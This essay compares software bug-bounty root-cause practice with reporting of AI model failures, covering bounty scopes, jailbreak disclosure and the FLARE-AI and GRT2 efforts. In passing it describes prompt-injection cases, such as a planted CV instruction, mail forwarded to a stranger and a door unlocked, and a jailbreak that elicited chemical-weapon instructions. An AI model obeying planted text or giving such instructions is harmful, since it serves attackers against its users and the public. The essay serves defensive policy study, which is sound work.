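# Bug bounty reports and threat models: do root-cause classes from software security work for AI systems?

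## How bug reports feed a threat model in software security

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of them let a stranger read, change or break things that the program should protect. The company that wrote the program finds some of these mistakes, and outsiders find many of the rest. Big software companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security problems within published rules. Google has run one since 2010 and paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Microsoft began in 2013 and had awarded more than $60 million by early 2025, according to its *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community*.

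A company can use a single bug report to fix one bug, but a few hundred reports, sorted by what went wrong, also show which mistakes its programmers keep making, and so what it should defend, test and redesign. This sorting is routine for ordinary software. Whether it also works for trained AI models is much less clear, and judging that requires a fairly exact understanding of the ordinary process.

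### Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and root causes

In software security, a vulnerability is a specific exploitable fault in a specific product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), exploiting the fault must also cause harm by leaking secrets, changing data or stopping a service. The programme runs CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, and authorises organisations, often the products' makers, to give each vulnerability a number, such as CVE-2024-30051.

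A weakness is a general type of mistake that produces vulnerabilities. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a public list of these types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its more than 900 entries form a tree, with the most abstract at the top and those tied to a particular technology at the bottom. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* recommends labeling vulnerabilities with entries from the two lowest levels where possible, because an abstract label gives an engineer little to act on.

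The root cause of a failure is the condition whose removal would prevent that failure and others like it. Finding it largely means looking past the report's wording, because people who report bugs describe effects ("gain privileges") and circumstances ("unauthenticated remote attacker"). MITRE wants the condition that made the effect possible, such as "missing authentication" or "improper bounds check".

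### Threat models and STRIDE

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect and from whom, the ways it could fail, and what its makers do about each. Ideally, a team writes it before the product ships. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes a common method. The team lists the system's uses and assets, then draws a data flow diagram. Shapes represent programs, data stores and outside parties, and arrows show the data moving between them. Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, where data cross between areas that deserve different levels of trust. For each element of the diagram, the team then asks which of six kinds of threat apply, known together by their initials as STRIDE.

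| Threat | Meaning | Example in an online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false claim of identity | A stranger logs in as a customer |
| Tampering | Unauthorised change to data | A visitor alters a price |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A buyer disowns an order, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | A leak to people without permission | One customer sees another's orders |
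| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | The shop goes down during a sale |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer acquires an administrator's powers |

The team records each threat with a severity and a countermeasure, and the finished list is a starting point for a security test plan. Microsoft warns that STRIDE is mainly an aid for novices and no substitute for thinking like an attacker. But Adam Shostack, who ran the method at Microsoft in the 2000s, found that many engineers didn't know how to "think like an attacker", which is a good reason to give them a checklist.

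That checklist came out of bug reports. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, traces the element-by-element method to an unpublished analysis by two colleagues of CVE entries and cases from the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), the team that receives vulnerability reports. They found that particular threats clustered at particular kinds of element, so engineers now look for them there. Shostack notes that the list concentrates on issues for which Microsoft releases updates, and that another company might need a different list. A threat model based on bug reports will have the same gaps as the reports.

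### One fault, three reports

GitLab's *PSIRT Case Lifecycle* describes how the company handles a report from arrival to closure. An invented case shows what each step does. Suppose a company sells software for online shops, help desks and accounting. Within a few months, a bounty hunter reports that the search box in the shop software can show other people's orders. A customer reports getting into the help-desk software without a password. The company's own testers find a form in the accounting software that can delete records.

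Staff first check that each report is within scope and ask the reporter for any missing details. The scope is the list of products and problem types that the reporting programme accepts. GitLab allows its analysts five days for this check. All three reports pass it.

An engineer then tries to reproduce the failure. In the shop example, this takes only a minute, because entering the same text in the search box of a test copy brings up the same strangers' orders. The engineer also works out which versions have the fault.

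Next comes the cause. The shop asks its database for information in a language called SQL, and its code builds each request by gluing the customer's text into a command:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
        + "' AND item = '" + item + "'"
```

If the customer's text contains a quotation mark, the database treats the mark as the end of the item's name and what follows as part of the command. A visitor can then add a condition that is always true, and the database returns every order it holds. The other two products also insert text directly into commands, in code that other teams wrote. The leak, the false login and the deletion therefore share one weakness, although sorting the reports by effect would have put them in three separate groups. The weakness is number 89 on the list and is usually called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89* defines it as building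 an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the special characters that could change the command.

The company publishes three CVE records because the products do not share the faulty code. It puts the same CWE label on each, since the CVE rules require a record to state the type or cause of the vulnerability and recommend CWE for this. The engineer also rates the severity of each fault, typically with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10. The rating helps the company decide how fast it must act.

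For the repair, the tempting option is to filter out quotation marks. This works badly. MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly: a program that strips the apostrophe blocks some attacks and also stores the wrong name. Lists of forbidden input have gaps, too, which attackers look for and find. The better repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command to the database with blanks in it and supplies the values separately:

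```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = @customer AND item = @item"
```

Whatever the customer types can now only fill a blank. (A programmer can still spoil this by assembling commands out of strings inside the new mechanism, and MITRE's entry warns against exactly that.)

While developers write the fix, a GitLab security engineer does variant analysis, the search for other instances of the reported fault. In the example, this means looking for every database call, in every product, whose text is built by joining strings. Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018) describes how a company can automate the search. After the root cause analysis, staff write a query that matches similar code, run it, and send the results for repair. They keep the query in a central store so that security teams can run it again. One such query, for a fault in the Edge browser,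 found four more vulnerabilities, all critical. Another found nothing new in the component with the original fault but several instances in other parts of Windows, which is a reason to search widely.

A security engineer then reviews the fix and sends it back if it is inadequate. After release, the case goes into monthly or quarterly statistics.

### From counts to design

How those statistics are used matters most for the threat model, and Microsoft has publicly described its own practice. In April 2024, the company announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would publish the root cause of its CVEs as CWE labels, after decades of using a private taxonomy. Lisa Olson, who wrote the announcement, explains that MSRC determines the root cause of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products, identifies trends, and gives the data to product engineering teams so that they can "systematically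 understand and eradicate security risks". Olson names no case in which a trend changed a design, so the announcement is stronger evidence that the practice exists than that it works.

Public labels can also show customers where a vendor's development practices need work. A month earlier, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, had asked all software makers to supply accurate labels for this purpose. It also asked companies to make eliminating whole classes of vulnerabilities a business goal.

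In the invented company, the count shows three SQL injections from three separate teams. One careless team would need training, but the same mistake made independently by three teams suggests that the company's tools make it easy to make. On the data flow diagram, the path from each text field to the database crosses a trust boundary. The old threat model was based on the assumption that every program cleans its own input. The new one drops that assumption, lists the threats (spoofing for the login, tampering for the deletion, information disclosure for the orders) and includes one countermeasure for all three products, a ban on building SQL from outside text.

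Google argues in its handbook on secure and reliable systems that turning a sentence like that into a coding guideline does not scale by itself, because every developer has to know the guideline and every reviewer has to check it. Google instead designed a database library that accepts only query text a developer wrote in the source code, so the compiler rejects a query with a user's words in it. Some features need free-form SQL, and a security engineer can approve exceptions for them. There are so few exceptions that one engineer, working part-time and in rotation, reviews them for hundreds to thousands of developers.

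The test suite now also includes the three inputs from the original reports and the search for joined strings, so a programmer who reintroduces the fault finds out before release. Old reports can also be useful for testing bug-finding tools. Microsoft scored an AI bug-finding system against five years of confirmed MSRC cases in two Windows components. The system found 96% of the cases in one component and all of them in the other.

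### What the loop takes for granted

Using bug reports to build a threat model rests on four assumptions: the fault has a location, it can be reproduced, different analysts would name the same cause, and removing that cause removes the whole class of faults. These assumptions hold often enough in code that people seldom state them.

The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities by their location in the code. Two problems are separate vulnerabilities if someone could fix each without fixing the other. If a numbering authority can't tell, it should issue a single CVE number. The rule makes sense because an engineer can usually identify the faulty lines of code.

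One demonstration is convincing when the fault can be reproduced reliably. The search box leaked the same orders each time, so a single successful attempt proved that the fault existed, and repeating it after the repair showed that this particular attack no longer worked. Faults that depend on timing are harder to reproduce, even in ordinary software, and an engineer may have to try many times before the failure recurs.

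Agreement about root causes is less reliable. In its 2024 guidance, MITRE concedes that the industry does not yet label them accurately at scale, and advises people to check a label with a colleague who has slightly different skills. NIST's *CWE Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 05/17/2024* (2024) compares the American standards agency's labels with Microsoft's for 14 vulnerabilities. It counts 10 pairs as aligned, but only 7 of these were identical. In the other 3, one label was a more specific version of the other.

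In one of the four mismatches, the labels were null pointer dereference (the program tries to use an address that points to nothing) and uncontrolled resource consumption. One label seems to name a mistake and the other its effect. In another mismatch, the labels were use after free (the program uses memory it has already released) and race condition (an error of timing). The timing error may well have led to the memory error, in which case both analysts were right but labelled different steps in the same sequence. Fourteen cases are far too few to estimate a general rate of disagreement, but Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE work at MITRE, describes similar confusion in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026). He reports that labels are becoming more precise, but that inexperienced people and language models still sometimes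 choose a label based on the outcome.

Analysts can also disagree about how far back to trace a bug's cause. *Safe Coding* (2025) attributes SQL injection and memory errors to the same cause: widely used programming constructs are safe only under conditions that developers must ensure themselves, and developers inadvertently violate those conditions. That seems right, and it is a good reason to redesign libraries and languages, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to fix a particular bug.

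SQL injection is about the most favourable case for the idea that removing a cause removes a class of bugs. With a parameterised query, the database can never interpret input as an instruction, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). The database system MySQL has offered parameterised queries since 2004, yet twenty years later CISA and the FBI still called SQL injection prevalent, after attackers had exploited it in a file-transfer product and hit thousands of organisations. David C writes that it is now rare on websites, and credits better defaults that followed a decade of breaches. Both accounts can be true if parameterised queries work wherever developers use them and much commercial software had not used them.

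Fixes that don't address the root cause fail sooner. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google team that studies attacks on zero-day vulnerabilities (those with no fix yet), found that four zero-days from 2022 were variants of ones attackers had already used in 2021. SC Media's *2022 zero days dominated by old vulnerability variants* reports that in a Windows case and a Chrome case, the vendors had blocked the demonstrated attack but had not fixed the root cause.

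### Terms for AI systems

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that an automatic process has adjusted using examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known kind, the large language model, takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. The prompt often combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and documents from other sources. An agent is a model that can use software tools to search, send email or run code, and that chooses each step based on the last result. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or using a classifier to screen inputs and outputs.

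A jailbreak is prompting that gets past a model's safeguards against harmful output. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions even though the text's source has no authority to instruct it. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application to try to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the system will read later. In David C's example, a recruiting system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it.

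As with the shop's search box, a developer has joined a command and a stranger's text into one string. But a database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query relies on that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

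## Which AI failures can be reported, and to whom

A company can only classify the reports that it accepts. For example, an AI assistant might read its owner's email and be able to send replies. Under the rules of several large AI companies in 2026, an outsider who discovered that a hidden instruction in an incoming message made the assistant forward private mail to a stranger could expect a reward for reporting it. Someone who found a jailbreak that got the assistant to explain how to make a dangerous chemical might have to apply to a separate programme and sign a secrecy agreement, or might find no programme at all. A customer who noticed that the assistant made up court cases would probably get a feedback button.

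The scope rules therefore filter failures before any reach the threat model. If the company later counts its cases, it will find only prompt injection, and readers won't be able to tell whether jailbreaks and invented facts were rare or excluded by the rules. Shostack's caution about gaps in Microsoft's threat list matters even more here, because AI companies exclude some of the failures the press reports most often.

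### What 264 companies accept

The fullest evidence on these rules comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), which covers 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. The companies come from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and include model developers, app makers and sellers of data-science tools. Ninety-six of them (36%) had no public channel for security reports, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address.

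Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. In those policies, Piao and colleagues found 140 statements that a particular type of AI failure was in or out of scope. These are the counts for six of the types:

| Type of failure | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a proprietary model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
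| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (falsehoods presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage covers only the policies that mention that failure, so 27% for jailbreaking means 3 companies out of 11, and those 3 are about 1% of the whole sample. (Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucination in their introduction, but 1 in 7 is 14%.) A company may still fix AI failures that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has a policy that doesn't mention AI, but it has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.

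Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 (17%) proactive because these companies state how they handle AI reports. Only nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in any detail what they accept and why. Most of the others only add AI products or the names of attacks to a list, and eight send AI problems to a separate channel that doesn't pay. The largest group, 115 companies (44%), is silent about AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are classed as restrictive, nearly all because they have no reporting channel.

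Companies that accept AI reports mostly treat them like other bugs. Of 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used their ordinary price list. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less.

In explaining why they excluded model failures, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the failures could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem. The software process assumes that failures can be reproduced and patched. If a company excludes the failures that don't meet those assumptions, the reports it accepts will be the ones that do, so a study of accepted AI reports would make the process look better suited to models than it is.

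Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on press reports, and with 260 papers from four security conferences. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of the 264 companies accept reports about such content problems. Researchers and companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give much more attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), but these account for less than 10% of the incidents.

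The comparison shows that a large class of real failures has almost no way into bounty data. The figures can't show which failures do the most harm, because journalists notice a chatbot that insults people, a company may handle a data theft quietly, and security conferences publish work on security.

Companies have also been slow to add new types. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said explicitly that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies reacted much faster to prompt injection and jailbreaks after the release of ChatGPT.

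### Google's line between security and content

Policies are most likely to accept an AI failure when they describe it by the security goal it affects. Of the 32 statements about goals such as data access, authorisation or system integrity, 29 put the failure in scope. Piao and colleagues take this to mean that most companies seem to consider a leak of customer data a vulnerability whether SQL injection or prompt injection caused it.

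Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which began in October 2025, follows this principle closely. It pays for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It also covers some phishing attacks, unauthorised use of features and lasting denial of service. The top standard reward is $20,000, for changing someone's account or data through a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. The same attack on a second-tier product, such as the developer tool AI Studio, earns up to $15,000. A leak of sensitive data from a product in either tier also earns up to $15,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories in all and a maximum reward of $30,000 with bonuses.

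The press accounts seem to conflict on whether Google accepts reports of prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that it is out of scope, along with jailbreaks and "alignment issues", while TechRadar lists it among the accepted vulnerabilities. Two examples in *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* suggest how both can be right. In one, a planted instruction makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, a planted instruction sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. Google apparently pays when an injection does a listed kind of harm, but not merely because a model obeyed planted text.

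Judging reports by their effects is a reasonable way to decide which ones to pay for, but it is an awkward start for root-cause analysis because analysts see only the cases whose effects qualify. Suppose outsiders catch a model obeying planted text a hundred times, and in three of those cases the model could also send email. The bounty program would collect only those three. An analyst might well conclude that the email feature was dangerous and miss that the model obeys planted text whether or not it can send email.

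Google told researchers that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems because it is meant to collect reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and bad content through its products' feedback tools, with details of the model and the context. Piao and colleagues quote two further reasons from Google's policy: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

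The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works for rude language but not for weapons, because a chemical attack could harm people outside it. Google's better argument is that some answers add nothing to what attackers already have. Google (2023) had already excluded harmful answers that were available online, and a company can defend that exclusion without claiming that all jailbreaks are harmless.

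Infeasibility is also a weaker reason for excluding reports than it seems. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, written for an earlier programme, distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections against misuse at scale. Piao and colleagues took their title from this passage and treat it as typical reasoning for keeping content problems out of scope. But Google wrote it for a programme that offered rewards for abuse reports, so a company can evidently accept reports about a problem that it doesn't expect to eliminate.

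### Separate routes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI runs two public programmes. Its security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that exceptional critical findings can now earn up to that amount. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a victim's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, and ways around the company's account controls.

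Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's safety bounty. The company may make an exception, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A missing permission check fits that condition much better than a tendency spread through a model's parameters. Otherwise, people who find jailbreaks have to wait for a private campaign on a particular kind of harm. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to apply, covered a single product, and asked for a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

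Anthropic also started with universal jailbreaks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack unreleased safety classifiers through the bounty platform HackerOne. In 2026 the company opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and published a draft severity scale for them. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and excludes techniques that reveal them.

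Microsoft made more AI-specific changes to its policy than any other company in the study by Piao and colleagues, which covers changes up to August 2025. Most of the changes concerned rewards. Microsoft also describes the types of AI vulnerabilities it accepts rather than just naming them. One type is an input that reliably produces a highly unexpected output. The company also publishes a severity table for AI vulnerabilities.

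### The dispute over channels and secrecy

Many people who find jailbreaks have no safe way to report them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both authors have first-hand experience of the problem and a stake in it. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. In August 2026, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes.

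They tried the two feedback functions that Google recommends. The thumbs-down button offered a few labels but gave no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. The other was a legal complaint form, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither had a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, as opposed to a particular bad response. This may be the most serious defect for root-cause work, because bad responses show little about their causes without a record of how people got them.

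SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply and couldn't tell whether anyone had read the report or acted on it.

The complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic is secrecy. Researchers who join their bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, even after it has been fixed, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Many jailbreaks work on models from several companies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may warn the other companies. The developers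 also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a motive to grade them low.

There is a good case for some secrecy. Criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it, and instructions for a pathogen remain dangerous after the jailbreak that produced them has stopped working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let confidentiality agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts, provided that researchers could tell governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period. The remaining disagreement is over permanent silence about the mere existence of a repaired jailbreak, and the case for that looks weak. Software companies have long managed with embargoes of a few months. Permanent silence also prevents outsiders from counting jailbreaks by type, as anyone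 can count software vulnerabilities using CVE records.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks shows that a company can work with looser terms. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to Anthropic's need to show that it had a credible process after an alleged jailbreak reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5 days after its launch. Their explanation is plausible, but the subject may matter too, because defenders can patch software that a jailbroken model helped someone attack but have no comparable fix for a published weapon design.

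They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite legal scholars who have described this incentive, and OpenAI's testimony for a bill limiting developers' liability, which it later stopped supporting. This shows that companies worry about liability, but not that any company has ignored a report because of it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company ignored a report for that reason or because it had too few staff to answer.

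In the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want year-round programmes covering a wide range of harms, published grading criteria, narrower secrecy agreements, and regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies. Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, notify every affected developer, and coordinate publication, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software vulnerabilities since 1988. Google's main objection is that fixing content problems takes a long time and varied work, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Even if fixes are slow, that is a poor reason to refuse reports.

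### What it takes to run a jailbreak programme

Programmes that accept jailbreak reports have drawbacks, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) broadly welcomed them in joint advice published in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They saw the programmes as a way to keep safeguards effective after release and to build a habit of responsible reporting. The two bodies distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes and use the term "safeguard bypasses" for ways around a model's safeguards. Their advice draws on AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a contest in attacking AI agents, Professional Security reports.

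The agencies want a developer to review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting the public to take part. The developer should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. A jailbreak may depend on a long conversation, and the company's staff could not reproduce it from a screenshot of the last answer.

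They also warn that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that developers need sound basic security practices first. Report volume is already a problem for ordinary software. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes how Google froze its bounty for open-source software at a time when technology companies were complaining of large numbers of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. Anyone with access to a chatbot can attempt a jailbreak, so a paid, fully open jailbreak bounty would presumably attract many weak reports too.

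The NCSC and AISI leave open what to pay, how to repair a reported weakness, and how to rate its severity, all of which are routinely settled for software bugs. Severity is particularly hard to rate when nobody knows where a model will be used. The agencies also don't know how public the programmes should be, or how companies should handle an attack that works on several models. They add that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

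People can also report failures through contests. Gray Swan, the AI security company behind the contest that AISI judged, relaunched its arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest can collect many attacks on a problem chosen in advance, but it is less useful to someone who finds a different problem by accident.

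### Twelve forms and a common one

Someone who knows a failure can be reported still has to work out where to report it. If a travel company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the cause may be the travel company's software or a model from another company, and the user may not know whose model it is. A jailbreak that works on models from five companies is relevant to all five, and possibly to others.

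*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Its broadest term is "flaw", which means a condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a stated or implied policy, whether or not anyone attacks it. The invented court cases would therefore count as flaws. Most of the 12 systems cover less. Some accept only vulnerabilities, others accept only incidents that have already happened, and company-run systems accept only reports about the company's own products.

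The forms range from 7 fields, in OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, in a system run by MITRE for attacks on AI. Reporters give up on long forms, but short ones give engineers too little to work with. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a failure they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and where the person was, since laws differ. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name.

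The systems' categories don't match, either. Some sort reports by type of flaw, others by the attacker's tactics, and others by the harm done or the system affected. Several have no categories. The hijacked email assistant could be filed as a prompt injection in one system, a deceptive tactic in another and a privacy harm in a third. Adding up totals from different systems would therefore be meaningless, and converting one system's categories to another's would require someone to reread each case. Software security has the same problem on a smaller scale when analysts disagree about a CWE label, but they are choosing from the same list.

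Longpre and colleagues built a common form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or sending such material can itself be a crime, so a yes to the third question stops the ordinary submission, and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine what the reporter sees next. Only 6 of the 30 possible fields are compulsory.

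The reporter then identifies the affected system and classifies the flaw and its harms. The list of flaws comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of common security risks, and the list of harms comes from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI failures. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report, which the reporter can keep or send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. By default, the software stores nothing centrally.

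This form addresses the narrow scope of existing ones and some of the duplicated work. Several developers helped design it, but it can't make a company act on a report that the company's own rules exclude. Researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for some questions. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or companies to sort them faster.

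## What a report about a model has to prove

A reporter who has found an open channel still has to convince the company that something is wrong. For code, one demonstration is enough, as it was for the invented shop's search box. In May 2026, the rules of Anthropic's public bounty for its infrastructure and code required steps to reproduce the problem and a working proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the attack succeeds.

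One bad output from a model proves much less, because everyone expects some bad outputs. Suppose a company's documentation says that its chatbot gives a bad answer to 1% of prompts. A user who sends in one bad answer has only confirmed the documentation. A more useful report would show that the chatbot fails on far more than 1% of prompts, or that its failures are concentrated in one kind of prompt. An average can hide this. If one test prompt in a hundred asks about a law that doesn't exist, and the chatbot gets all of those wrong and everything else right, the documented rate is still 1%.

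### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a reporting process for systems that everyone expects to make mistakes. As in software disclosure, the reporter tells the vendor privately and publishes later, but the process changes what counts as a valid report. For a spam filter, a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only lead to a routine update of the training data, but a report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is valuable.

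To tell these apart, they judge each report against the model card, a document in which the developer describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. FLARE-AI's definition is broader because it also covers implied policies. The intent should include numbers where possible. A malware detector's card might give a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files and one miss per ten malicious ones. The scope lists known problems that the vendor doesn't expect to fix within a year. The reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. A single sample can be enough if the failure is so bad that a developer would consider even one unacceptable.

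The vendor can reject a report because the samples don't support the claim, because the behaviour is intended or out of scope, or because the samples are biased and a fair sample would show no violation. Software vendors have no real equivalent of the last reason. It is open to abuse because often only the vendor has the data that would settle the matter, so it could dismiss a valid complaint by asserting that the model is within its normal error rate. Cattell and colleagues would therefore let the reporter appeal to an independent panel that can see the vendor's confidential data. Once the vendor or the panel accepts a report, the reporting system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a problem that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next.

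The weakness is that the vendor writes the card, and a model can't violate a card that contains no promises. Cattell and colleagues note that the French company Mistral's card for a model meant for other developers to build on was too sparse for their process. Their partial answer is a "common use" clause, which would bring a widespread use into scope even if the vendor had never mentioned it, but they don't specify how widespread the use must be. The clause seems reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how people use the model, and it is usually the vendor who knows.

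### Generative Red Team 2

The proposal got a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. The AI Village, a volunteer group that runs AI events there, organised the trial, called Generative Red Team 2. Participants in the group's 2023 event had looked for single examples of bad behaviour, but this time the AI Village wanted proper evaluations. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a filter meant to catch harmful requests and answers.

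*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and produced 200 reports in two days, and that the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Staff from the institute and its safety-testing partner, the UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor. They paid for reports that justified a change to OLMo's model card, which deliberately contained claims the model could not meet.

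The panel judged reports by significance, evidence and consistency. A report was significant if it showed a violation of the card. For evidence, the panel looked at how the reporter had sampled and altered the prompts, and how many they had used. McGregor and colleagues describe consistency as a check on whether the behaviour violates the documentation, while AI Village's *Rubric* uses it to check whether a published test already covers the case. Under the rubric, a claim that contradicts an existing test needs stronger evidence than a claim about something nobody has tested. This is sensible, since the earlier test is evidence too, but it discourages people from checking whether the existing tests are any good.

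The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the flaw was insignificant. Most often, the reporter had given one example of a known kind of failure, which is what software bug bounties teach people to do. After half a day, the organisers changed the prizes. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced that the main bounty would rise tenfold to $500 and that a single valid prompt that violated the card would earn $50. The panel judged all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. The organisers then barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier, so a jailbreak could earn money only by showing that the card needed changing.

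McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who was annoyed when the panel rejected his single-prompt jailbreaks. He then earned some $50 bounties and was annoyed again when the rules became stricter, but he went on to show more systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total. The researchers believe he would have given up without the small payments and would not have done the better work without the stricter rules. One person's story is weak evidence for how to structure prizes, but a company that pays for single bad outputs should expect to receive as many as people have time to produce.

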